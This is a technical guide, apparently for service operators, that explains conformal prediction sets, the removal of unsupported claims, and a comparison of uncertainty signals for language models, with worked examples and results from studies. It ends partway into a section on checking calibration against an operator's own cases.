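Suppose a support desk uses a model to sort messages into a fixed list of categories, and wants the model to give a set of possible categories that includes the right one 90% of the time. The permitted error rate, α, is then 0.10. The desk also needs n messages that have checked categories and were not used to train the model. In this example, n is 99.

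1. Score each checked case as 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right answer. A high score means that the right answer surprised the model.
2. Sort the scores and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is the 90th smallest score. Say it is 0.85.
3. For a new case, keep every answer that scores no more than 0.85, which means every answer with a probability of at least 0.15.

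If a new message has four possible categories with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, their scores are 0.30, 0.80, 0.94 and 0.96. The set contains the first two categories.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 checked ones, the score of its right answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case step 3 keeps the right answer. The argument only requires that the cases be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would make no statistical difference. The model's probabilities don't have to be calibrated.

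The number of checked cases still matters. With only eight, the formula sets the threshold at the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the sets must include every possible answer. The 90% is an average over the samples of checked cases the operator might have drawn, so the long-run rate for any one threshold typically differs from 90%, by about 3 percentage points with 99 cases and about 1 point with 999.

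This simple score can produce empty sets. If ten categories each have a probability of 0.10, none reaches the 0.15 cutoff. A common alternative gives larger sets when the model is unsure. It scores a checked case by adding up the probabilities from the most likely answer down to the right one. If the threshold for this total is 0.92, the four-category message still gets two answers (0.70 + 0.20 = 0.90), while the ten-category case gets nine.

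### What the 90% refers to

The chosen hit rate is an average over many sets. Suppose that 80 out of 100 sets contain a single answer, which is right 95% of the time, and that the other 20 are larger and contain the right answer 70% of the time. The first group has 76 hits and the second has 14, so the overall hit rate is 90%. But a user who sees one of the larger sets should expect only a 70% chance that it contains the right answer.

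Even specialists mistakenly apply the hit rate to individual cases. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) interprets a set of two diseases at the 95% level as a 95% probability that the patient has one of them. Hullman and colleagues compare this mistake to a familiar misreading of confidence intervals, and they cite medical papers that call the method's uncertainty "personalized" or "individualized". No method can guarantee a hit rate for each individual case without assumptions about the data.

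An operator who plans to act automatically on one-answer sets should therefore measure the error rate of those sets separately. That rate may be close to the target. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) built 95% sets for 25,000 photographs. Coverage (the share of sets that contain the right answer) stayed between 94.6% and 97.8% across several ranges of set size.

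Coverage can also differ between groups of users or types of request. If 900 English requests have 92% coverage and 100 Portuguese requests have 72%, the average is still 90%. The operator can calculate a separate threshold for each language, but then each group needs enough checked cases. Nine cases are the minimum for a 90% target, and the threshold must then be the highest of the nine scores, which will probably make the sets long.

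The guarantee no longer holds when new cases differ from the checked ones, for example after a product launch brings in unfamiliar questions. It also fails when the model is replaced, because the old threshold was based on the previous model's scores. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of unfamiliar cases by adding heavy blur, snow or frost to their photographs. On hard images, the median set grew from 15 labels to between 41 and 63, depending on the type of damage. The longer sets made up for much of the damage, but coverage tended to stay around 80% in the samples they tried, short of 95%. Some newer methods adjust the threshold after each observed miss, but they need the right answers soon after the predictions.

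### Sets of free-text answers

Free text has no fixed list of answers to score. *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that standard conformal methods need a list of the possible outputs or an approximation of one. One way to approximate the list is to sample ten answers, group them by meaning, and score each group as 1 minus its share of the samples. A correct answer that appears in three of the ten samples scores 0.7.

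If the samples for a question don't contain the right answer, no threshold can include it, and the question gets an infinite score. With 99 checked questions and a 90% target, the 90th smallest score is infinite if ten or more questions lack the right answer. The operator then has to draw more samples, use a better model or accept a lower rate. More samples help least with the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied, where the model gives the same wrong answer nearly every time.

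### Removing claims until the rest meets a target

For longer replies, *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) proposes deleting doubtful claims from a single reply instead of offering several replies. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) sets out the procedure. A language model splits each checked reply into claims, and a signal such as the model's own confidence is used to score each claim. A checker marks which claims the facts support. For each reply, the operator records the highest score among the unsupported claims, then sorts these scores and picks the deletion threshold with the same formula as before.

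With 99 checked replies and a 90% target, the threshold is again the 90th smallest value, say 0.62. If a new reply has claims scored 0.90, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.40, the system keeps only the first two. It has a 90% chance of removing every unsupported claim in a new reply, because that is the chance that the highest-scoring unsupported claim is at or below the threshold. It also removes any true claim that scores at or below the threshold.

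Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, measured how much text survives. They had GPT-6 Luna and the much older Llama 3.1 8B answer questions from three public datasets after up to three searches of Wikipedia passages. Each claim's score depended on how closely it matched a retrieved passage and how closely that passage matched the search query. These are the results for GPT-6 Luna on two of the datasets:

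| Dataset and target | Replies with any text left | Claims kept | Remaining replies with every claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, no removal | 100% | 100% | 65.3% |
| Natural Questions, 80% | 79.3% | 63.0% | 78.1% |
| Natural Questions, 90% | 51.4% | 36.0% | 84.5% |
| Natural Questions, 95% | 17.2% | 10.7% | 89.1% |
| TriviaQA, no removal | 100% | 100% | 85.3% |
| TriviaQA, 80% | 98.5% | 98.2% | 85.7% |
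| TriviaQA, 90% | 74.4% | 69.7% | 89.4% |
| TriviaQA, 95% | 51.2% | 43.2% | 95.6% |

An empty reply counts as fully supported because it contains no unsupported claim. At the 95% target on Natural Questions, about 98% of all replies passed, but that includes 83 percentage points from empty replies. Of the replies a user would see, 11% contained an unsupported claim. An operator who promised users that 95% of the replies they see are fully supported would break that promise, even though the method met its target.

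The Natural Questions results also suggest that the score was poor at distinguishing among the better claims. Raising the target from 80% to 95% removed more than four-fifths of the claims kept at 80%, but the share of kept claims that were supported rose only from 86.8% to 90.2%. A better score would keep more text at the same target.

The study used only 60 questions per dataset and repeatedly split them into 30 for setting the threshold and 30 for testing. With 30 questions, raising the target from 92.5% to 95% moves the threshold from the second-highest recorded value to the highest. On the third dataset, HotpotQA, this change cut the share of GPT-6 Luna's replies that had any text left from 67.3% to 36.5%. Each model family also judged whether its own claims were supported, so the figures for the two models aren't strictly comparable.

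Some operators may prefer a less demanding target. *IntroConformal* (2026), which deals with models that describe images, limits the expected share of unsupported claims among those kept. A reply with one unsupported claim out of 20 fails Rehman and Yeh's test but counts as only 5% in this average. This target suits long descriptions in which each detail matters a little, but not dosing instructions, where the one wrong claim could be the dose.

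Deleting individual claims works badly for reasoning. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) argues that judging each claim independently is adequate for biographies but fails when a statement depends on earlier ones. If the system removes the second step of a proof, the third may no longer follow. Rubin-Toles and colleagues (2025) address this by filtering a graph of the steps, so that each remaining step keeps the ones it relies on. Their guarantee requires knowing the true logical dependencies, which may be unavailable in practice.

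### Trials in which sets helped people

People still have to choose an answer from the set, so their accuracy depends on more than coverage. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extremes, an expert who always recognises the right answer when it is in the set and a guesser who picks from the set at random. With two-answer sets that contain the right answer 90% of the time, the expert would be right in 90% of cases and the guesser in 45%.

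*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomized trial with 450 people. The participants identified objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, emotions in Reddit comments, or types of names in Wikipedia sentences. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the coverage of the sets to that of the three-answer lists. The sets averaged 1.7 to 2.5 answers, and their length varied with the model's uncertainty.

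People with conformal sets were more accurate than people with three-answer lists on all three tasks, and the differences were statistically significant. On the emotion task, average accuracy was 59.1% with the sets and 55.4% with the lists. Another 50 people then did the emotion task with longer sets, which had the same target coverage but averaged 2.77 answers instead of 2.49. Their accuracy was 56.9%. The sets had no consistent effect on speed.

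Most of the benefit came when the set contained a single answer, so it's hard to tell whether people gained from seeing alternatives or from a clear signal that the model was confident. A single answer with a recalibrated percentage might have worked as well, but the trial didn't test that display. On two of the three tasks, the model alone was more accurate than people who were shown sets. It got 67.2% right on the emotion task. An operator who is free to automate such a task might get better results without the person.

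The sets may have helped people judge when to trust the model. The screen introduced each set with its coverage rate, as in "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of". On the emotion task, people chose an answer from the set 92% of the time. People given three-answer lists saw the same coverage rate but chose from the list 94% of the time. The differences were similarly small on the other two tasks, and this comparison wasn't part of the preregistered analysis. The wording also repeats the common misreading, since 92% was the average rate, not the probability for the set on the screen.

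### Where sets helped little

Zhang and colleagues found a more mixed result with 600 people, who each labelled 16 photographs using a list of 1,000 labels. One group saw no predictions. The others saw the model's top answer, its top ten answers, or a conformal set. Only the single answers and the top-ten lists came with the model's confidence scores.

| Images | Top answer | Top ten | Conformal set |
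|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, undamaged, about 8 labels per set | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Easy, damaged | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Hard, damaged, about 30 labels per set | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Hard, damaged, about 91 labels per set | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

The sets did worst on easy images, where the model's top answer was right and the extra labels only gave people more wrong answers to choose from. On hard undamaged images, accuracy with the sets dropped from 74.2% to 52.8% when the average set grew from about 8 labels to about 51.

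Sets had their clearest advantage over the other displays on hard, damaged images, but they didn't always help. When the sets for these images were smaller, people who saw them were nearly twice as accurate as people who saw no predictions, who labelled 23.6% correctly. People without predictions got 52.2% right on the images with larger sets, about the same as people with sets. The other displays made people less accurate than no help at all, probably because they trusted wrong suggestions. Nine out of ten sets for these images contained the right label, but many people failed to find it among about 90 others.

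Participants didn't seem to notice which display served them best. On average, they were willing to pay between $1.70 and $1.84 to use their display again, whichever one they had seen, although each display had raised average earnings by less than a dollar. Asking users which display they value most is therefore a poor way to choose one.

In an earlier comparison, Babbar and colleagues (2022) found that people trusted sets more than single predictions, but each group had only 15 people. Cresswell and colleagues also object that the experimenters picked images to highlight cases where the single prediction was wrong or the sets were small, which breaks the conditions for the coverage guarantee.

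### Restricting the choice to the set

An operator can also forbid answers outside the set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) compared this restriction with a version that let people choose "Other" and name any label. The 2,751 participants made about 194,000 choices on images with 16 possible labels. People working alone got 76.0% right, and the classifier alone got 84.8%.

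People were more accurate when they had to choose from the set than when they could also answer "Other", at every useful coverage target. With the "Other" option, they had to judge whether the set was missing the right answer, and apparently they often chose "Other" when it wasn't. The researchers also chose the coverage target by testing which one led to the best human decisions. A higher target leaves the right answer out less often, but it makes the sets longer and the choice harder, so the best target for accuracy may be well below 99%.

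A user who must choose from the set will be wrong whenever it lacks the right answer. Suppose the sets contain the right answer in 90 of 100 cases. An expert working alone would get 70 of those 90 right, and six of the other ten. When limited to the sets, the expert gets 81 of the 90 right and none of the other ten. Accuracy rises from 76% to 81%, but the system has caused at least six errors the expert would not have made alone. A hospital might not accept those errors in return for higher overall accuracy.

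*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) gives operators a way to cap how often such harm occurs. Tests using human predictions from two earlier studies showed a trade-off between accuracy and harm, so a strict cap can sacrifice some of the gain in accuracy.

Harm can also be concentrated in certain groups of cases, even when people are free to ignore the set. In Cresswell and colleagues' object task, the model was poor at recognising bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and mobile phones. People given sets tended to do worse on these objects than people with no help, although the sets raised accuracy overall. This analysis was unplanned and covered 20 kinds of object, so it is not direct evidence about groups of people. In the long-tail simulations, an adjusted score raised decision accuracy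 for the worst-served classes and lowered it only slightly for the best-served. Those simulations included no real decision makers, so an operator would still need to test the adjustment with users.

### No single best way to use a set

Hullman and colleagues object that a set doesn't contain enough information to determine a decision, because it doesn't show which of the possible answers is more likely. For example, a doctor might assess a photo of a skin condition and get the set {psoriasis, melanoma}. Suppose referring the patient to a specialist has a loss of 3, while waiting has a loss of 10 if the patient has melanoma and 0 otherwise.

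If the calibrated probabilities are 0.70 for psoriasis and 0.20 for melanoma, waiting has an average loss of 2 and is the better choice. If they are 0.45 each, waiting has an average loss of 4.5 and referring the patient is better. The threshold of 0.15 from the first example gives the same set in both cases, so a doctor who sees only the set can't tell whether to wait or refer.

People fill this gap in different ways. Some participants in Zhang and colleagues' study chose a label first and then looked for it in the set, while others read the set first and considered only the labels in it. Hullman and colleagues show how much the method matters, using an example with three conditions, A, B and C, whose probabilities before anyone sees the set are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. After seeing the set {B, C} with a stated hit rate of 95%, one person might divide the 95% in proportion to the earlier probabilities,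 which gives B 63% and C 32%. Another might rule out A and give B and C 50% each. Neither calculation is generally correct, because both ignore how often this particular set contains the right answer.

One reply is to choose the action whose worst outcome, across the answers in the set, is least bad. According to Hullman and colleagues, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) proved that this is the best strategy for a decision maker who knows only the set and its coverage rate and wants the best guarantee against bad outcomes. The doctor would refer the patient in both cases, since the worst outcome is a loss of 3 with a referral and 10 without. That is reasonable when a missed melanoma is the main concern. But when the probabilities are 0.70 and 0.20, referring leads to a higher average loss than waiting, and a clinic that applied this rule to every patient could overwhelm its specialists.

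*Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) instead minimizes expected loss under the worst-case distribution consistent with the coverage rate. That distribution can put some probability on answers outside the set, so an unlikely but disastrous answer can still affect the decision even if the set omits it. The paper also designs the sets and the decision rule together.

Prediction sets are also harder to act on when the action changes the outcome, as a treatment does. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) considers a separate set of likely outcomes for each available action. The cautious rule compares the worst outcome in each set and picks the action whose worst outcome is best. The paper examines what kind of coverage guarantee would justify this rule.

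Hullman and colleagues don't conclude that operators should avoid sets, since people may not use probabilities ideally either. A calibrated probability also reflects only the information available to the model, so a doctor who has examined the patient may have good reason to depart from it. Sets fit some tasks better than others. In interviews reported by Lu and colleagues (2022), clinicians described using them to rule out critical conditions that would make a treatment risky. For that purpose, a doctor needs to know which conditions remain possible, and a dangerous one matters even if it is the least likely in the set.

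## Compare the signals on the same questions

A signal's AUROC depends on the questions and the model, so comparing figures from separate studies rarely shows which signal is better. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 compare several signals under the same or nearly the same conditions. Hobelsberger and colleagues tested stated confidence, sequence probability, repeated answers and a combination on one small model. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* covers three open reasoning models and 17 tasks. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) gave 1,810 clinical questions to ten open models.

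The table shows AUROC, followed by expected calibration error (ECE) where the study reports it. Different rows should not be compared with each other.

| Model and task | Questions | Stated confidence | Sequence probability | Repeated answers | Combination | Comparable within the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, yes or no | 500–973 | 0.646 / 0.183 | 0.673 / 0.203* | – | 0.687 / 0.160* | Starred only |
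| Llama 3.2 3B, answer in a passage | 310–638 | 0.573 / 0.124 | 0.836 / 0.122* | 0.758 / 0.149 | 0.844 / 0.062* | Starred only |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trivia | 500–994 | 0.700 / 0.309 | 0.841 / 0.147* | 0.793 / 0.134 | 0.841 / 0.167* | Starred only |
| Llama 3.2 3B, school mathematics | 500–988 | 0.548 / 0.335 | 0.838 / 0.104* | – | 0.786 / 0.081* | Starred only |
| Three reasoning models, mathematics | 2,730 | 0.734 | – | 0.706 | 0.842 | Yes |
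| Three reasoning models, science and related subjects | 6,387 | 0.758 | – | 0.666 | 0.802 | Yes |
| Three reasoning models, humanities and other subjects | 4,492 | 0.704 | – | 0.633 | 0.749 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B, clinical | up to 870 | – | 0.686 / 0.097 | 0.837 / 0.051 | – | Yes |
| s1.1 32B, clinical | up to 870 | – | 0.773 / 0.128 | 0.861 / 0.065 | – | Yes |

The "repeated answers" column uses five answers for Llama, two for the three reasoning models and ten for the clinical models. For the reasoning models, stated confidence and the combination also use two answers.

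In the Llama rows, the unstarred scores come from separate runs. On trivia, the model got 50% of its answers right in the stated-confidence run and 61% in the sequence-probability run, so the two signals were tested on different sets of mistakes. The starred ECE values also look better than an operator would get at first, because Hobelsberger and colleagues rescaled those scores using the test data.

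Two larger comparisons don't fit this table. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) analysed 685,000 answers from 12 open models, mainly with calibration plots. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) had 14 models grade students' answers to 14 questions and reported each signal's average rank.

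### Which signal ranks best

Sequence probability is hard to improve on for short answers from a model that doesn't reason at length. Across the four Llama tasks, its AUROC averaged 0.80, against 0.79 for a combination that needed ten extra answers. Hobelsberger and colleagues favour the combination for its calibration, but an operator who has a set of checked answers can recalibrate sequence probability.

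Repeated sampling works better for longer answers. The clinical models named an option and explained their choice, and semantic entropy over ten sampled choices beat sequence probability by 0.15 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.09 for s1.1. Explanations add many tokens whose probabilities carry little information about the choice of option.

Müller and colleagues found a more extreme problem with claim-conditioned probability. For each token, this method measures how much of the probability lies on alternatives that keep the meaning, then multiplies the results. A 500-token answer in which every token scores 0.99 gets an overall score of 0.007, so nearly every long answer looks doubtful.

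Stated confidence does much better in reasoning models than the Llama results suggest. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* measures it as the average confidence of the answers that match the majority. With eight answers per question, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.814 in mathematics, 0.783 in science and 0.726 in humanities, compared with 0.794, 0.755 and 0.713 for agreement.

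Some subjects are exceptions to these averages. On law questions, agreement among eight answers had an AUROC of 0.668, compared with 0.594 for stated confidence. Agreement also did better on competition mathematics (0.900 against 0.817) and slightly better in physics and engineering. In all three subject groups, an operator who gets stated confidence from only one answer would do better with agreement among eight, but would have to generate eight times as many answers.

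Müller and colleagues, by contrast, found no meaningful relation between stated confidence and correctness in any instruction-tuned model without reasoning. Reasoning models did somewhat better, especially OpenAI's open gpt-oss models on hard science questions. One of those, gpt-oss-20b, was also one of the three models in the more favourable study, so the choice of models probably explains part of the disagreement.

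The timing of the confidence question may explain more. Müller and colleagues asked for a confidence number after the model had answered. In the reasoning study, the model had to give both in the same reply, so it could assess its confidence while working out the answer.

### Which signal is best calibrated as it comes

Agreement among sampled answers usually gives the most realistic raw confidence scores. In Müller and colleagues' tests, answers that appeared more often among ten samples were more often right on both multiple-choice and arithmetic questions. Stated confidence clustered around a few high values, and P(True), the probability the model assigns to its answer being true, was close to 1 for most answers in several models.

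The multiple-choice test may have made agreement between repeated answers look like a better signal than it would be in normal use. The models judged each of the four options separately as right or wrong. A model that rejected every option would agree with itself every time and be correct on three out of four judgments.

Semantic entropy, which is computed from repeated answers, also did better in the clinical results, with ECEs of 0.051 and 0.065, compared with 0.097 to 0.168 for the token-based signals. But entropy isn't a probability, so its calibration error depends on how the evaluator converts it to one.

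For Llama on passages, stated confidence had a lower ECE than repeated answers (0.124 against 0.149), which seems to contradict this pattern. The error was small mainly because the questions were easy for the model, which was right 86.8% of the time and stated 97.6% confidence on average. Stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.573. The repeated-answer score, an average similarity between answers, was too low on average but ranked the answers much better.

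Müller and colleagues warn that when a signal is always high, its ECE falls as the model becomes more accurate, even if the signal is no better at picking out wrong answers.

Training also affects the probabilities that models assign to multiple-choice letters. Müller and colleagues compared about 20 models on 25,316 questions and found that instruction tuning usually pushed nearly all the probability onto one letter. The reasoning models from DeepSeek and Qwen spread it more realistically, apparently because their reasoning covered several options before the final answer. The gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral, which are also reasoning models, did not show this improvement. Calibration measured on one provider's reasoning model may therefore be a poor guide to another's.

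### What a combination adds

The reasoning study averages stated confidence and agreement. Suppose two answers both give 1887, with stated confidences of 90% and 80%. Agreement is 1 and average confidence is 0.85, so the combined score is 0.925. If the answers differ and the chosen one has 90% confidence, agreement is 0.5 and the score is (0.5 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.70.

This two-answer combination raised AUROC (on a 100-point scale) by 12.9 points in mathematics and 6.4 points in each of the other subject groups, compared with stated confidence from one answer. Six more answers added only 4.2 points in mathematics and about 2 elsewhere. Two answers can only agree or disagree, and stated confidence separates cases that would otherwise be tied.

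Most of the extra gain in mathematics comes from one small test. The AUROC rose by 23 points on 60 competition problems, but by only 7 and 9 points on the two large sets, which together have 2,670 questions. On those two sets, the two-answer combination barely beat stated confidence from eight answers (0.816 against 0.812 on average), which is still a good result because it needs only a quarter of the answers.

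The exact weights hardly matter. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* reports nearly the same AUROC for a wide range of mixtures, and it drops only when one signal has almost no weight. The two signals also become more correlated with more samples, which helps explain why further samples add little. The average is not a probability of being right, so an operator who needs one should recalibrate it.

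Hobelsberger and colleagues instead multiply two uncertainty measures: the answer's negative log-probability and its average difference in meaning from ten other sampled answers. If all the answers repeat the same mistake, the second measure is zero, so the product is zero even if the answer had a low probability. For high-risk uses, they suggest taking the larger of the two measures. This sends more cases to review, but either measure can then trigger a review on its own.

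In the same study, asking for five answers in one call gave about the same results as making five separate calls, with an average AUROC difference of 0.03 for stated confidence. The better method varied by task, so an operator can start with the cheaper single call and check whether separate calls improve the ranking.

### Clinical specialties and stronger models

The same signal can work well in one clinical specialty and poorly in another. Testoni and Calixto also tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 using only semantic entropy, which had an AUROC of 0.95 in clinical psychology, 0.90 in cardiology, 0.75 in gastroenterology and 0.71 in clinical laboratory science.

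Some of this variation is probably noise. GPT-4.1 got about 90% of the cardiology and gastroenterology questions right, which leaves only about 15 wrong answers in each set of 145. The clinical psychology result depends on six or seven wrong answers.

In speech-language pathology, GPT-4.1 was right 31% of the time and semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.50. Every other model did almost as badly on these four-option questions. A faulty answer key would produce this pattern, though the study doesn't test that explanation. The paper also reports 0.016 for the average of ECE and Brier score in this specialty. That is implausible, because at this accuracy a signal that can't separate right answers from wrong ones would have a Brier score of about 0.21 or more.

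The signals did not rank answers better for more accurate models. Semantic entropy had its highest AUROC on Llama 3.2 3B, which was among the least accurate models, and AUROC was sometimes lower for the accurate GPT models than for small open models. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that larger models make far fewer errors that vary between samples than smaller models do, but about as many errors that repeat.

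Prediction sets ranked the models in yet another order. With a 90% target, the sets contained the right answer 93.8% of the time for DeepSeek-R1, 90.1% for a biomedical Llama model and 85.5% for Llama 3.1 70B. Llama 3.1 70B missed the target in all six specialties tested, although semantic entropy worked well on it. One possible reason is that the validation questions used to set its threshold differed from the test questions.

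Testoni and Calixto also tried a signal that needs only one answer. They counted the tokens, self-directed questions and uses of "Wait" in a model's visible reasoning, and trained a simple regression on checked answers. The AUROC was 0.793 for DeepSeek-R1, well above sequence probability, and 0.769 for s1.1, about the same as sequence probability.

The regression had the lowest ECE of any signal in that test (0.014 and 0.039), but it had an advantage because it was trained on checked answers while the others used raw scores. The clues also differ between models. More uses of "Wait" were associated with lower accuracy in DeepSeek-R1 and higher accuracy in s1.1, so an operator would have to train a new regression for each model.

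### Agreement on a grade

For automatic grading, the simplest measures of agreement worked best. Li and colleagues asked each model to grade an answer five times and compared 14 ways to turn those replies into an uncertainty score. The entropy of the grades had the best average rank by AUROC (4.7), followed by the share of the most common grade (4.8). Semantic entropy based on the written explanations came last (10.0).

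Two replies may both award two points but give different reasons, one citing the student's use of evidence and the other the conclusion. Grouping the replies by meaning then shows disagreement that doesn't affect the student's grade. Which measure worked best varied more between exam questions than between models or prompts, and average ranks don't show whether even the best measure is accurate enough to act on.

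Grade entropy also ignores the size of a disagreement. The grades 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 and the grades 3, 3, 3, 0, 0 have the same entropy, but the second set could mean a much more serious error. A school that cares about large errors should also look at how far apart the grades are.

### Few results for the strongest models

Only one of the five studies, by Li and colleagues, tests leading commercial models from several companies, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It compares only signals based on repeated answers. None of the five studies covers a flagship model from the second half of 2026.

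One reason is that many commercial services hide token probabilities and full reasoning, so researchers can't compute all the signals on the same answers. Repeated sampling is also expensive when each answer includes thousands of reasoning tokens. Open models are easier to rerun under fixed conditions, which matters for a benchmark, but their results give operators of commercial models little direct evidence.

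### Why benchmarks disagree

Wrong labels can make a good signal look mediocre, especially when the model is accurate. Suppose a signal separates right from wrong answers perfectly, but an automatic judge mislabels 5% of answers at random. If the model is right 60% of the time, the measured AUROC falls from 1 to about 0.95. If it is right 90% of the time, the AUROC falls to about 0.84, because nearly a third of the answers marked wrong are actually right.

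The clinical study has less of this problem because its questions have fixed options, which leave much less room for judging errors than free text does. A small model interpreted the 5–6% of replies that broke the required format. It matched human labels in 92 of 100 checked cases, so mistakes at that step would affect only about one answer in 200.

A judge's mistakes do more damage when they share a bias with the signal. Consider 100 short answers and 100 long ones, with 80 correct in each group. A signal that simply gives short answers higher scores has an AUROC of 0.5. If the judge marks 20 of the correct long answers as wrong, the measured AUROC rises to 0.62. Sequence probability also tends to favour short answers, so such a judge could unfairly make it look better than agreement.

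Length can still help predict whether an answer is correct. Testoni and Calixto found that longer reasoning went with lower accuracy in both clinical models they examined. To check whether such a link is real or comes from a judge biased by length, an evaluator can have people grade a sample of short and long answers without seeing the judge's labels.

In some benchmarks, it is also obvious from the question how difficult it is. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 school problems right and 30 of 100 olympiad problems right. A signal that only separates the two types has an AUROC of 0.81 on the combined set and 0.5 within each type. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* reduces this effect by calculating AUROC within each task before averaging, although questions within a task can still differ visibly in difficulty.

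Signals are also hard to compare when a model is very accurate, because it makes few errors. If a model gets 57 of 60 problems right, each of the three errors determines a third of a signal's AUROC. The AUROC of gpt-oss-20b's stated confidence from one answer had a standard deviation of 21 points across repeated draws on the 60 competition problems, but only about 2 points on 1,319 school problems. A published ranking based on a few dozen errors is weak evidence for choosing one signal over another.

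### When the prompt or the answer changes

A confidence score should stay about the same when someone rewords the prompt without changing its meaning, and it should change when the answer's meaning changes. A signal can fail either test even if it has a good AUROC on one fixed prompt.

Zhang and colleagues found that stated confidence is sensitive to wording. In the reasoning study, a second pass produced a confidence score from the model's finished reasoning. Changing only the instructions for that pass moved the average AUROC in mathematics from 0.676 to 0.738. In ordinary prompts, a plain request for a confidence score worked better in mathematics than one that told the model to reflect on its certainty (0.732 against 0.694).

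Label probabilities also depend on the prompt's format. Instruction-tuned models put 99% of their probability on the letters A to D with one of Müller and colleagues' four prompts, but only 26% with another. Dividing each letter's probability by the total for all four removes this difference in scale, though changing the prompt may still change which letter is most probable.

The sequence probability of a free-text answer can change with its phrasing, even when its meaning stays the same. Agreement between sampled answers avoids this problem if you group the answers by meaning, but rewording the question may still change the answers the model gives.

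Semantic entropy has the opposite weakness, because it describes the whole set of samples. In the lighthouse example, with seven answers for 1887, two for 1889 and one for 1878, the entropy is the same whether the system shows the user 1887 or 1889. Agreement is 0.7 for 1887 but only 0.2 for 1889. An operator who compares candidate answers, or shows one that isn't the most common, should therefore use agreement, the share of samples that support a given answer.

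An operator can check for both problems before launch by rewording a few dozen prompts and by scoring a deliberately wrong answer beside the right one. For sampling methods, spreading the samples over several wordings takes no more compute than drawing them all from one, and it can reveal answers that depend on phrasing.

### Access, cost and typical failures

| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost per answer | Typical failure |
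|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few tokens or a short second request | Gives right and wrong answers the same high number |
| Sequence probability | Token probabilities | Almost none | Penalises long answers and facts with many possible wordings |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One short request | Stays near 1 for most answers |
| Sample agreement | Text only | One to nine more full answers | Misses repeated mistakes and splits over several valid answers |
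| Semantic entropy | Text and a way to compare meanings | About ten more answers, plus comparisons | Misses repeated mistakes and doesn't score a particular answer |
| Stated confidence averaged with agreement | Text only | One more full answer | Misses mistakes that the model repeats with high confidence |
| Regression on visible reasoning | Full reasoning and checked answers | Almost none after training | Relies on clues that differ between models |
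| Classifier on internal activations | An open-weight model and checked answers | Almost none after training | Gets worse on unfamiliar kinds of question |
| Prediction set | Scores for candidate answers and checked cases | The cost of the underlying signal | Misses its target when new cases differ from the checked ones |

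## Test and recalibrate the signal on one's own cases

To find out how often an answer marked 90% is right in a particular service, the operator needs real cases with checked answers. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw cases at random from real traffic. For each one, record the answer, the signal, and the versions of the model and prompt.
2. Have people check the answers without seeing the signal.
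3. Sort the cases by signal level and plot the accuracy at each level.
4. Use one half of the cases to fit a mapping from the signal to accuracy, and choose the threshold.
5. Apply the mapping and the threshold to the other half, and report only those results.

### Drawing and checking the cases

Complaints and escalated cases make a poor sample because they contain more errors than ordinary traffic. When errors are rare, the operator can still check a larger share of the low-scoring answers. This doesn't distort the accuracy at each signal level, but any overall figure must weight each level by its share of ordinary traffic.

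It helps to store the signal in its original form. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026) describes recalibrating Laya, a small model that reads a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. The logs rounded these probabilities to four decimals, which turned many of them into zero. For questions with 12 options, the fitted correction flattened the probabilities by a factor of 4.2 or 2.25, depending on which tiny number replaced the zeros. A language model wrote and labelled all 1,065 test items, so the figures are more useful for illustrating the method than for predicting results elsewhere.

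Checkers make mistakes too. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set a threshold meant to keep the error rate among accepted answers below 10%, then flipped some labels at random. The system accepted 85% of a small Qwen model's answers to school science questions with the original labels, 57% with 5% of the labels flipped, and under 9% with 10% flipped.

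Random checking mistakes mostly reduce coverage, because they make the accepted answers look worse than they are. A checker who tends to believe fluent answers does more harm by missing errors. A second person can reveal this bias by checking some of the answers independently.

### Plotting accuracy by signal level

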